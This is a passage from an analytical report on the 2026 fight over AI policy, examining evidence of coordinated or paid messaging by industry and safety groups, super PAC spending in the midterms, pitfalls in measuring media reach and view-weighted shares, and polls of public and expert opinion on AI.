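Johnston has a side in this dispute. He founded The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors the practices of leading AI companies, and Model Republic is its publication. His counts depend on judgements about what is an attack and what is a tie to industry. A researcher with the opposite sympathies might make those judgements differently, though that isn't a reason to reject the counts.

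How he chose the accounts is a bigger problem. He included them because they were promoting the criticism, so they were bound to show a lot of it. Suppose a sample contains 30 accounts with industry ties, which post 2,400 attacks, and ten without, which post 600. The accounts with ties supply 80% of the attacks in the sample. If thousands of smaller accounts outside the sample post another 9,000, the same 30 accounts supply only 20% of all attacks. The smaller accounts might still be repeating the 30, but showing that would require knowing who posted each argument first.

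Choosing accounts because they were busy in September can also exaggerate the spike. Those accounts will tend to look quieter in August, even if the total number of attacks on X hardly changed, because different accounts may have been busy then. A researcher can avoid this by choosing accounts based on their activity in July and then measuring what they did in September.

The timing also has an innocent explanation. A post with more than 100 million views will provoke many people who already dislike the safety movement, and they will react in the same few days without coordinating. Amodei's essay calling for the pacing of frontier AI was a second trigger, and Johnston thinks it probably explains the attention to METR.

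The arguments weren't new either. In October 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had denounced an "AI safety industrial complex", according to Fortune (2025). Three days before Coxon resigned, the German physicist Sabine Hossenfelder released a video about being offered money to warn that AI would kill everyone. Anyone who had watched it, with or without ties to the industry, had a recent reason to suspect a paid campaign.

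Affiliation is also weak evidence of coordination. Someone at a venture capital firm may sincerely oppose AI regulation, and may have joined the firm partly for that reason. Leading the Future exists to fight strict AI laws, so it is unsurprising to find it among the loudest critics of safety advocates, just as it is unsurprising to find the Future of Life Institute among Coxon's admirers.

Organisations with a financial or political interest in light regulation were prominent in the backlash, and the White House amplified it, so it was not purely a spontaneous reaction from ordinary users. Johnston's evidence doesn't establish that these organisations planned it together, or that it would have been much smaller without them.

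### What would show coordination

Tracing usually starts with similar posts made at similar times, but these occur by chance more often than people expect. Suppose 40 people who have never been in contact each post the same argument once, at a random moment in a 16-hour day. They form 780 pairs, and each pair has about a 1 in 480 chance of posting within a minute of each other, so one or two such pairs should turn up by luck. Breaking news bunches posts together, which produces more of them.

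Other kinds of evidence are harder to explain away.

| Observation | Could it happen without coordination? |
|---|---|
| Many accounts make the same argument on the same day | Easily, if they are reacting to the same news |
| Accounts share unusual wording or the same factual mistake | Yes, if they copy one another's public posts |
| The same accounts post near-identical text within minutes, on several unrelated occasions | Rarely |
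| Several accounts use material before anyone has published it | Only if each has its own source |
| Accounts work from a common script, contract or payment | No |

Johnston had evidence of shared wording in an earlier case, which he described in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (January 2026). He pointed to suspicious similarities between posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale, who were attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. A dozen people suddenly discussing an obscure bill in similar language is stronger evidence of coordination than dozens of people reacting to the most talked-about post of the month. Even so, Johnston said only that the similarities "hint" at coordination. He asked whether the influencers were being paid but didn't claim to know.

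People can also coordinate a message without deceiving anyone. Coxon's friends helped him plan a launch, and press offices routinely plan launches too. It matters more whether readers can find out who is behind a message, which depends on whether the speaker or the funder discloses it.

### The charge against safety advocates

The opposing charge is that warnings about AI are themselves a paid campaign. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes how the Trump administration adopted this charge and how critics dismissed it as a distraction from growing public concern.

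Some versions of the charge have the same weakness as Johnston's study. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacks METR because its chief executive has advocated open borders and because it works with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that gets more than half its funding from the US government. Neither point shows that METR's tests are wrong or that anyone tells it what to say. Similar language doesn't prove central control either. A map of the "AI existential risk ecosystem" by the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt includes hundreds of separate university labs, nonprofits and blogs, and a defender of effective altruism told Fortune (2025) that these groups were far from a single machine.

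The largest sums cited are also misleading. Nathan Leamer, head of the advocacy group Build American AI, complained to the New York Post of a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism". The Post supported his claim with a report by the conservative Bull Moose Project, which said that donors centred on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. The Pixel Envy blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the newspaper's account deceptive. Coefficient Giving also funds global health programmes and other causes, so its total spending does not measure its spending on AI safety. A second figure in the report, $611 million, combines grants to safety organisations with gifts to groups with undisclosed donors and to political candidates, though gifts to candidates may have nothing to do with AI.

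There is better evidence that safety advocates organise their publicity. In April The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a San Francisco Bay Area gathering about how to warn the public that rogue AI could wipe out humanity. The speakers included Jeffrey Ladish, who had left Anthropic in 2022. In June the Center for AI Safety advertised for a social media manager at $120,000 to $160,000 a year, Huxiu reports. The job included finding creators and video editors who would keep passing on the centre's material, which the advertisement called "build the amplifier network". The advertisement shows what the centre intended, but finding out whether the network exists would require tracing the resulting posts.

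### Paid advertisements and paid creators

The Future of Life Institute's campaign is the easiest to follow because the institute announced it. According to Huxiu, it launched Protect What's Human in February 2026 with an initial budget of up to $8 million. The money went mainly to Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, including $1.2 million for television, streaming and social media in North Carolina. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, spoke in support of the campaign.

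The public relations firm People First recruited creators for the campaign. It sought construction workers, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans with followings of any size, and paid them 10 to 15 working days after they finished. The campaign's support looks more spontaneous than it is unless each creator mentions the fee. The creators' opinions may still be sincere, since a construction worker who worries about AI might happily accept money to talk about it.

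The campaign's two main advertisements, *Wisdom* and *Hands*, show children on bicycles, farmers, carpenters and young parents, with a closing line about human hands having built America. An AI safety group paid for both, but a researcher who searched for "extinction" or "superintelligence" would miss them.

Build American AI has paid for messages on the other side. According to Huxiu's account of WIRED's reporting, it offered TikTok creators with mid-sized followings $5,000 a video. The creators followed a script in which AI safety rules would make America lose the technology race, and were paid within days. The group is a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, and it doesn't have to reveal its donors, according to the tracker Citation Needed. Its director complains about money behind "doomerism", but his own organisation also puts money behind its message. OpenAI told WIRED that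 it had no organisational relationship with Leading the Future and had given it no company money.

Hossenfelder's story is much harder to check. According to Huxiu, a lobbying organisation offered her a high fee to say that AI was about to destroy humanity. The organisation would not name its client, and it had already written the script, chosen the papers she should cite and decided how frightened she should look. She refused. Her account is direct testimony that somebody made such an offer, but because the client is unknown, the offer can't be traced to the Future of Life Institute or any other safety group. She said that people were also paying for optimistic videos and that most creators never disclose these deals.

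Huxiu suggests that much of the online fear that looked spontaneous was funded and deliberate from the start. The article documents several paid campaigns but doesn't estimate what share of worried posts came from them. It is also far harder to prove that a campaign produced the opinions people now hold than to prove that it existed.

Companies such as Meta and Google keep archives of political advertisements, which can fill some gaps because they show who paid for an advertisement and roughly how much it cost. The archives are less useful for tracing paid creators, because someone who takes a fee and uploads an ordinary video hasn't bought an advertisement from the platform, so the video may never enter the archive. A complete trace needs the archives, contracts or invoices, and the creators' own accounts.

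### Following money through the midterms

Campaign filings provide the firmest evidence of funding, because American super PACs must report their donors and election spending. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 election cycle, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that they spent most of the money before November.

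The two main networks are Leading the Future, which wants light national rules that override state laws, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Each has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given Leading the Future $12.5 million by the end of 2025. Each man's total eventually reached $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. Their donations are hard to reconcile with one accusation from September, that safety advocates were working to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic.

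Which side spent more depends on which groups are counted. In June, Fortune (2026) reported spending of $22 million by "pro-innovation" groups and nearly $28 million by "pro-safety" PACs, using figures from the newsletter Transformer. Citation Needed's July figures cover only the two main networks, with $24.7 million for Leading the Future and $20.8 million for Public First. The safety side leads only in the earlier comparison, which includes more groups.

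Money raised is harder to measure than money spent. In July the networks told CNBC (2026) that they had raised more than $200 million, but the six super PACs in Citation Needed's tracker had reported raising $85 million. Much of the difference is probably pledges and money held by nonprofits. The tracker also shows that Public First's committees spent more than twice the $9.2 million they had reported raising, most likely because committees must disclose election spending within days but report donations less often.

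The radio station WYSU (2026) reported that in February Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to the super PACs. Citation Needed says that Anthropic is the network's chief funder, but Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be used on elections. A gift with that condition can still help the network's election work indirectly if it covers other costs and frees other donors' money for campaigning. Public First Action doesn't have to identify those donors, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the gift made.

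Some of Leading the Future's spending is also hard to trace. The super PAC routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's investigation. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

Public First sides with the safety advocates, but some of its funding comes from the AI industry, as does much of the money on the safety side. Sledge found that Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. A chart of industry against safety spending would therefore show two groups of AI executives and investors opposing each other, along with some donors from outside the industry. Newer safety committees complicate the comparison further. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that Guardrails Alliance spent $1.2 million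 against candidates whom Leading the Future supported, and that Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending.

Spending for or against a candidate is also an unreliable guide to that candidate's position. Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Its largest effort was in a Democratic primary in New York, where it spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

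Filings record a payment's date, amount and purpose but not what an advertisement said, so they can't show whether voters in New York heard any message about AI. Bores thinks they did, and said after his defeat that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

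## Measuring how many people a message reaches

Campaign filings show what a group paid for an advertisement but not how many people saw it. Quotation counts give a remark in a trade newsletter the same weight as one on a national front page. Researchers and media-monitoring firms try to correct for this by estimating reach. Some of their estimates are close to exact counts, while others include millions of people who never came across the message.

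### What the terms mean

In an invented example, a news site with 10 million monthly visitors posts a video about AI.

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Potential reach | People who could have seen the video | 10,000,000 |
| Impressions | Times it appeared on a screen | 200,000 |
| Views | Times somebody played it | 40,000 |
| Unique viewers | Different people who played it | 25,000 |
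| Engagement | Likes, comments, shares and other responses | 1,000 |

Advertisers and public relations firms define reach differently. Advertisers count only the people who had an advertisement on their screens at least once, according to *Anatomy of Reach in Video Advertising* (2025), a guide from the IAB, a trade body. Public relations firms usually mean potential reach, which the Coalition for Public Relations Research Standards' *Reach* defines as the number of different people who had an opportunity to see an item.

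"Impressions" is just as ambiguous. Macnamara (2024) notes in *Jim Macnamara's MEL Manual for Public Communication* that some people use it as a synonym for reach, while others multiply reach by the number of times each person could have seen the item. Under the second definition, an audience of 500,000 with three opportunities each counts as 1.5 million impressions, whether or not anyone saw the item.

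Views are more reliable, but each platform has its own rule for how long a video must play before it counts as a view. The same person can also be counted more than once. A platform can remove some of the duplicates by checking who is logged in, but outsiders can't do this across platforms, and the IAB acknowledges that the industry has no widely adopted method for doing so. A researcher who adds TikTok views to YouTube views therefore can't tell how many people the total represents.

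Share of voice can use any of these units. The Universal Marketing Dictionary's *Share of Voice (SOV)* gives the usual advertising formula, a brand's impressions divided by the impressions of all brands in its category, but also allows a count of mentions instead. The quotation shares in news studies count mentions, so a company could have 70% of the quotations about AI and a much smaller share of the audience.

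### How monitoring services score news coverage

Publishers can see how many people opened an article but rarely share the number. CoverageBook, a company that sells reach estimates, says on its website that it doesn't know how many people will read a specific page.

Monitoring services use the audience of the whole outlet instead. Medianet's *The truth about Reach in media reporting* (2025) gives an Australian example. The news site news.com.au had an estimated monthly audience of 12.6 million in August 2025, based on a panel of about 4,000 people, and services often record that whole figure as the reach of a single article on the site. Medianet, which sells media monitoring itself, compares this to shouting in the middle of Sydney and claiming that all 5.5 million residents heard.

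The error grows when a service adds up the audience figures for several articles. Agility PR's *Agility's use of Impressions in Monitoring* gives the example of a newspaper with a potential audience of 89 million that publishes ten articles in a month. The articles have 890 million impressions in the monitoring sense, but their combined potential reach is still 89 million because they all have the same potential audience.

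This can change which side of the AI debate appears to dominate. Suppose a site with 10 million monthly readers publishes ten articles quoting AI companies, each read by 20,000 people, and one quoting an AI safety advocate, read by 400,000.

| Method | Industry | Advocate | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the whole audience for every article | 100 million | 10 million | 91% |
| Count the audience once for each side | 10 million | 10 million | 50% |
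| Count actual reads | 200,000 | 400,000 | 33% |

The 91% is industry's share of the articles, ten out of eleven. Multiplying both sides' article counts by 10 million makes that share look like a measure of audience but adds no information about readers.

Scores can also change because the formula changes, even if the coverage stays the same. In *Upcoming Changes to Media Reach and Impressions on TRAC*, Ang told customers of one monitoring tool that its reach figures would now be based on a website's unique monthly visits. The company offered to recalculate the previous six months, so a customer comparing this year's AI coverage with coverage from two years ago would be comparing figures calculated with different formulas.

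The Institute for Public Relations' *Traditional media circulation, reach, and impressions*, an interim standard from 2012, specifies that these figures show how many people may have been exposed to an item, not how many read it. It also forbids multiplying them to reflect the supposed credibility of news over advertising. In an article for the institute, Tim Marklein recalls that some practitioners had been multiplying impressions by anything from two to ten. He would rather divide them, so that if only a tenth of a newspaper's readers are likely to read a particular story, its score is a tenth of the readership. He admits that the right divisor is often unknown.

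In its *Barcelona Principles V4.0* (2025), AMEC, the international association for communication measurement, rejects advertising value equivalents, which price news coverage as if it were advertising space. It asks for transparent methods and for evidence of outcomes, meaning changes in what people know, think or do, as well as outputs such as coverage. Macnamara similarly points out that the number of media impressions does not show how many people were impressed.

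Potential reach still has some use in distinguishing a national newspaper from a specialist newsletter, provided that the figures for both come from the same source. It shouldn't be used to claim that a warning about AI reached 890 million people.

### Counting views instead of videos

Online videos usually have public view counts, so researchers can skip the guesswork about outlets. They classify each video by camp and calculate a view-weighted share:

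view-weighted share = views of the camp's videos ÷ views of all classified videos

Suppose a researcher finds nine videos warning about AI, with 10,000 views each, and one video favourable to AI, with 910,000. The warnings make up 90% of the videos but have only 9% of the views.

| Sample | Warnings' share of videos | Warnings' share of views |
|---|---|---|
| All ten videos | 90% | 9% |
| Without the largest video | 100% | 100% |

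Both results for the full sample are correct. Most of the people making these videos were worried, but most of the viewing went to someone who wasn't. The 9%, however, depends entirely on one video. A different search might have missed it, and if a language model had misclassified it as a warning, the share would have been 100%.

The ten videos are normally a sample, so the researcher should give a range for the share. If they were all the videos that existed, there would be no sampling error. One way to get the range is bootstrapping, in which the researcher draws ten videos at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, recalculates the share, and does this thousands of times. About 35% of these new samples would miss the large video, while others would include it two or three times. The middle 95% of the results would run from 2.5% to 100%, so the original ten videos can't establish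 which side gets more views.

Removing the largest items is a cruder check, but easier to understand. It shows whether the finding describes a broad pattern or one hit video. The result without them isn't the true one, since the 910,000 views did happen. The researcher should also check the labels of the most-viewed videos by hand.

These precautions matter because view counts are extremely uneven. In *Web Video in Numbers* (2017), an older analysis of YouTube, the average video had 65,125 views and the median had 3,161. The top 0.1% of videos had about 26.7% of all views. Views of posts about AI can be just as uneven. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views, according to Fortune (2026), a small fraction of the number for Jacob Coxon's very similar post.

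### Memes and warnings on TikTok and YouTube

In *Memes > Doom* (2026), the political scientist Andy Hall and colleagues applied view weighting to about 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos. They searched for videos posted in 2026 that matched keywords related to positive or negative feelings about AI. Together, the videos had more than two billion views.

A speech-recognition program transcribed the videos, and two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, classified them. The models first removed irrelevant videos and judged whether the rest were for or against AI. They then rechecked those judgements under stricter rules, gave each one a confidence score, and sorted the remaining videos into a fixed list of topics. The researchers set the thresholds using samples they had checked by hand. They also watched many of the videos and decided that "adopters" and "resisters" described the two groups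 better than "positive" and "negative".

Adopting content beat resisting content by roughly three to one. The table shows the main topics within each group, weighted by views.

| Adopting AI | Share | Resisting AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memes and effects | 43% | Creative theft | 22% |
| Careers and productivity | 25% | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Creative tools | 15% | Job losses | 13% |
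| Education | 8% | General dislike of AI | 13% |
| AI companions | 4% | Existential risk | 8% |
| Scientific breakthroughs | 1% | Energy and data centres | 6% |

Opponents of AI art were the most organised part of the resistance, with their own hashtags and coordinated requests to take down AI content. Videos about job losses, particularly on TikTok, were often about manual and service work rather than the office jobs that AI companies warn about. Many of the most popular videos on existential risk were clips of Geoffrey Hinton and other well-known figures, or summaries of their views. Hall and colleagues conclude that popular videos about AI deal with immediate, personal matters, while AI companies talk about transforming civilisation, safety advocates talk about existential threats, and sceptical politicians talk about data centres.

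The three-to-one ratio could refer to either views or videos, because the researchers weighted topics by views but also write that adopting videos "outnumber" resisting ones. In the ten-video example, the choice between views and videos changed the warnings' share from 90% to 9%. The researchers also give no uncertainty range and no result that excludes the largest videos.

The ratio also depends heavily on memes. If it uses the same weighting as the topics, removing memes and effects would reduce it to about 1.7 to 1, and also removing creative tools would reduce it to about 1.3 to 1. On the same assumption, videos about existential risk had about 2% of the classified views, so moderate errors wouldn't make existential risk a leading topic in this sample, though a different set of keywords might.

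### Whether using AI cheerfully is a position

Most of the adopting videos don't address a specific policy question, such as whether governments should require testing before release, so they don't show a position on one. Someone who posts an AI-generated panda dance hasn't said what they think about testing, and the person who used ChatGPT to plan a way out of debt might well support a strict testing law.

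One reader commented under the article that using AI to make a video is a choice of tool, which is different from expressing an opinion about AI. Many of the memes only use AI as a tool, so they shouldn't be counted as support for the AI industry, just as a film shot on a digital camera isn't an endorsement of the camera's manufacturer.

The resisting side has the same problem. An illustrator who tells people to pick up a pencil may have no view on superintelligence, and a video on spotting deepfake scammers is closer to consumer advice than to resistance. Hall and colleagues' two groups therefore can't represent the industry and AI safety advocates. They do show which subjects viewers are likely to encounter, and the small share for existential risk is more informative about that than the overall ratio.

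This also helps explain how cheerful videos can coexist with polls in which worry about AI outweighs enthusiasm. People can enjoy a tool and fear what it will do to their jobs. A poll also counts each respondent once, while view counts give more weight to people who watch more and include viewers outside the country polled. Hall and colleagues warn that the ratio doesn't mean sentiment towards AI is positive. Another reader points out that the researchers classified what creators expressed, not how viewers reacted, so a video with two million views and a comment section full of complaints about "AI slop" counts the same as one that viewers loved.

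### What keyword searches miss

A keyword search finds only the videos that use the researcher's words and that the platform returns, and both filters can favour one side. Searching for "AI hack" and "AI art theft" will produce a different ratio from searching for "AI meme" and "superintelligence", even if nothing on the platform has changed. Choosing keywords for their positive or negative tone makes this worse, because the balance of positive and negative keywords affects the balance of the results.

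Platforms' search tools add their own bias. *The Invasion of Ukraine Viewed through TikTok* (2023) reports that TikTok's hashtag search returned videos in descending order of views. A researcher who stopped early would therefore have only the most-viewed videos. For *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That* (2025), Efstratiou ran identical searches through YouTube's official research interface 16 times over 12 weeks. The searches covered fixed dates around six past events, such as the Brexit referendum, so the results should barely have changed. By the end, the first and latest sets for some topics had only about 46% of their videos in common. Shorter videos and those with more likes appeared more consistently.

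The narrowest topic, the Higgs boson, was far more stable than the others. A researcher studying AI would probably do better to search for several specific subjects, such as a named bill or data centres' water use, instead of "AI", and to repeat each search on different days.

Hall and colleagues' sample seems to contain unusually popular videos. Its 25,000 videos had two billion views, an average of about 80,000 each. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (Steel, Ruths and colleagues, 2025) found an average of about 2,500 views in a nearly complete hour of posts from April 2024, and the most common number of views was about 100. The comparison is rough, because the years differ and Hall and colleagues included YouTube. Missing obscure videos also distorts a view-weighted share less than it distorts a count of videos, because those videos have few views. It could still distort the share if one side's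 audience is spread over thousands of small accounts.

### Drawing videos at random

Random sampling avoids the platforms' rankings. Every video has an identifier in its web address, so a program can generate possible identifiers and check which ones exist. Trying them all would take far too long, so Zheng, Keeney and colleagues narrow the search in *TubeStats and TokStats* (2026). On YouTube, a quirk of the search engine lets them find videos from the part of the identifier before a hyphen. TikTok's identifiers include the time of posting, so the researchers pick a random second and test tens of thousands of possible endings. Collecting a sample takes hours on YouTube and months on TikTok.

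Comparing search results with these samples shows how typical the results are. In one YouTube sample, a video with 150 views ranked above 68% of all videos. The 2017 analysis found a far higher median of 3,161 views. Its researchers collected videos with a crawler, a program that finds videos automatically, rather than with random identifiers, and they expected little or no bias towards popular videos. YouTube has changed since then, but a gap that large suggests the crawler missed many obscure videos.

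A random sample can also correct a keyword search. Suppose a search finds 3,000 adopting videos and 1,000 resisting ones. The researcher then classifies the AI videos in a random sample and finds that the keywords match 60% of the adopting videos but only 30% of the resisting ones. Dividing each count by its detection rate gives 5,000 adopting and about 3,300 resisting videos, so the ratio falls from 3 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1. The same calculation corrects a share of views, using the proportion of each side's views that went to videos the keywords match.

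A random sample of videos contains few on any particular subject. Steel and colleagues found that political commentary on police operations in Pakistan made up 0.025% of TikTok videos. If videos about AI policy were equally rare, a random sample of 10,000 would contain two or three of them, and probably none of the popular ones that account for most views. Random samples are therefore better for checking a keyword search than for replacing it.

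*TubeCensus* (2026) describes a list of 106 million YouTube channels whose videos make up roughly a third of the platform. A researcher could avoid the search tool by picking channels at random from this list and collecting everything they uploaded, but the list probably underrepresents small channels. Zheng and colleagues report that YouTube increasingly blocks automated requests, which makes videos harder to collect. They think this is partly because companies have been collecting its videos to train AI models.

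### Exposure, attention and persuasion

Even a perfect sample of views would measure only exposure, which means that a video played on someone's screen. Researchers can better measure what individuals see by asking them to donate their viewing histories. *SILC* (2026), a study of how to deliver short videos efficiently, collected histories from 100 TikTok users, who averaged 332 videos a day. One warning about AI a day would be 0.3% of the videos such a user sees. The histories also recorded how long users watched, which makes it possible to measure attention.

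Ranking videos by time watched instead of views can reverse their order. If 100,000 people watch all of a 20-second meme, they spend about 33,000 minutes on it. If 5,000 people watch half of a 40-minute documentary about AI risk, they spend 100,000 minutes, three times as long with a twentieth of the views. A share based on views will therefore tend to understate the attention received by the side that makes longer videos. Time watched is also an imperfect measure, because people leave videos playing while they do other things.

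Engagement shows that someone reacted, but it includes both angry and admiring comments. Recall is a more demanding measure, in which researchers ask people who saw a message what they remember of it. Macnamara points out that people who receive a message may still ignore it, reject it, forget it or do nothing about it.

To show that a message persuaded people, a researcher has to establish that their opinions changed after they saw it, that the change was linked to seeing it, and that nothing else explains the change. View counts can't meet these conditions. People who already worry about AI are more likely to watch a video warning about it, so viewers may be more worried than other people even if the video changed nobody's mind.

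## Surveys and experiments on public and expert opinion

Everyone in a survey's sample answers the same question, so surveys can show whether the public and AI researchers are split in the way that company leaders and safety advocates are. The US public is mostly not split this way. Majorities in both parties think AI is developing too fast, and the gap between the public and AI researchers is wider than most gaps between the parties. These results depend heavily on how pollsters word a question, whom they count as an expert, and whether they ask what worries people or what decides their vote.

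### What the public thinks, by party

The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, about two weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% shared the accelerationists' view that it was developing too slowly.

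Other pollsters have found a smaller party gap. In a poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Trump called AI fears a hoax in September, which may have changed some Republicans' answers, but YouGov used a different panel, so comparing the two polls can't confirm that it did.

AP-NORC also asked what the government's priorities should be. About eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, with little difference between the parties. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Republicans cared more about competing with countries like China, while Democrats cared more about environmental harm. About half of adults rated technological innovation as highly important. Respondents could rate every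 goal highly, so they didn't have to choose between control and innovation, a choice on which companies and safety advocates often disagree.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (August 2026) has the newest figures on general concern. In June 2026, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Pew gave no figures by party. A year earlier, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, according to Pew's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (November 2025).

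The 52% can't all be assumed to share safety advocates' concerns, because the question didn't cover what people were concerned about. Many may be worried about jobs, since 71% in the same survey expected AI to lead to fewer of them over the next 20 years.

Questions about extinction address the advocates' main worry more directly. *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a September poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Among both Trump and Harris voters, 17% thought this almost certain.

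CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reports that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. These findings are compatible, since someone can want better medical software but oppose superintelligence. Most of the public is therefore closer to the safety advocates than to the accelerationists.

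### How the wording changes the answer

The public can look enthusiastic or cautious about AI depending on the alternatives a pollster offers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI, includes a survey by Ipsos and Google in which 53% of Americans said that advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation mattered more than protecting industries through regulation. *Trump and AI* (2026), a September 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, asked simply whether they prioritised safety or innovation. Only 12% chose innovation, while 76% chose safety, including 73% of Republicans.

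The wording probably explains most of the 41-point difference, though opinion may also have shifted between the polls, and likely voters differ from other adults. Neither option in the Ipsos question mentioned safety. The question presented innovation as medical progress and regulation as protecting industries, which could sound like shielding companies from competition.

Questions about China show a similar effect. In December 2025 Fox News found that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In a poll that Hashim and colleagues cite, 60% wanted to slow AI down to make it safe "even if that means China gets ahead of us". Support was still high, but lower when the question explicitly mentioned China getting ahead.

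Offering a "not sure" option also affects survey results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63% said too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 16% chose "not sure." Nearly all of AP-NORC's respondents gave an opinion, and almost the same share said too fast (64%), but 27% said about right. Many people who call the pace "about right" may have no firm view.

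The effect is larger for Trump's handling of AI. AP-NORC found 31% approving and 67% disapproving. *Trump and AI* found 19% approving, 52% disapproving and 29% not sure. Although approval and disapproval were both much lower in the second poll, disapproval led by a similar margin, 33 points compared with 36. Among Republicans in *Trump and AI*, slightly more were unsure (42%) than approved (40%).

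Even a balanced question may show that many people have no settled view. The AI Index also reports a 2025 survey in which 41% of respondents nationally feared that federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27% feared that it would go too far, but about a third weren't sure. Democrats (45%) were only slightly more likely than Republicans (40%) to fear it would not go far enough.

### AI experts and the public

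The AI Index's main comparison of experts and the public comes from two Pew surveys. Pew questioned 5,410 American adults on 12–18 August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between 14 August and 31 October that year. The table shows how many in each group expected AI to have a positive effect over the next 20 years.

| Area | Experts | Public | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 50 |
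| The economy | 69% | 21% | 48 |
| Medical care | 84% | 44% | 40 |
| School education | 61% | 24% | 37 |
| Personal relationships | 22% | 7% | 15 |
| Elections | 11% | 9% | 2 |

The Index's summary describes experts and the public as agreeing that AI will hurt elections and personal relationships. That is fair for elections, but experts were three times as likely as the public to expect a positive effect on relationships. In the same surveys, 39% of experts and 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs. The public figure has since risen to 71%, but it isn't directly comparable with the expert figure, which dates from 2024.

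Experts also expect AI to improve faster than the public does. The Index draws on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a forecasting project run by the Forecasting Research Institute. When experts and the public differed over AI's future capabilities, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. According to the Index's detailed text, experts predict that generative AI will assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, 8.2 points more than the public predicts. The Index's summary gives 80% for experts and 10% for the public, but the 80% is almost certainly a misprint.

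AI companies tend to expect rapid progress and large benefits, while safety advocates expect rapid progress and fear disaster. In these results, the public doesn't fit neatly into either camp, because much of it seems to expect slower progress but still dislikes where AI is heading. The results are averages from separate surveys, though, so the people who expect slow progress may not be the ones who expect harm.

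The size of the gap also depends on who counts as an expert. Pew's experts were people living in the United States who had written for or presented at AI conferences in 2023 or 2024 and said their work related to AI. This definition captures technical knowledge well but leaves out most labour economists, teachers and doctors, who may know more about how AI will affect jobs, schools and hospitals. People who choose a career in AI are also likely to think AI is worthwhile.

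The mix of experts in a sample can reverse a survey's result. Field's industry respondents averaged 3.57 out of 5 when asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, and the safety researchers averaged 1.57. A sample with nine industry respondents for every safety researcher would average 3.37, which leans toward agreement, while an equal mix would average 2.57, which leans toward disagreement.

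A median can also hide a split. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put a 5% probability on outcomes such as human extinction. The median would be 5% if every researcher gave that answer, but also if 51 out of 100 said 5% and the other 49 said 50%, which would be a deep division. Readers need the full distribution of answers to distinguish these cases.

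### Being worried and making it a priority

People can be seriously worried about AI and still vote based on other issues. In a poll by the magazine The Argument, 25% of voters thought AI could drive humanity extinct but didn't rank it as an important issue. Only 6% of all voters listed AI among their top two issues.

Before the November midterms, safety groups said AI was a big election issue, while industry-backed groups replied that people didn't dislike AI enough to change their votes. Both could find support in the polls. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites two October surveys in which few voters named AI as the top issue. After the election, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cited a poll with a far higher number.

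| What the pollster asked | Answers naming AI |
|---|---|
| Most important issue in deciding your vote, in your own words | Under 0.5% |
| Most important problem facing the country | 3% |
| Top two issues | 6% |
| How much AI and data centres affected your vote for Congress | 56% "crucial" or "major" |

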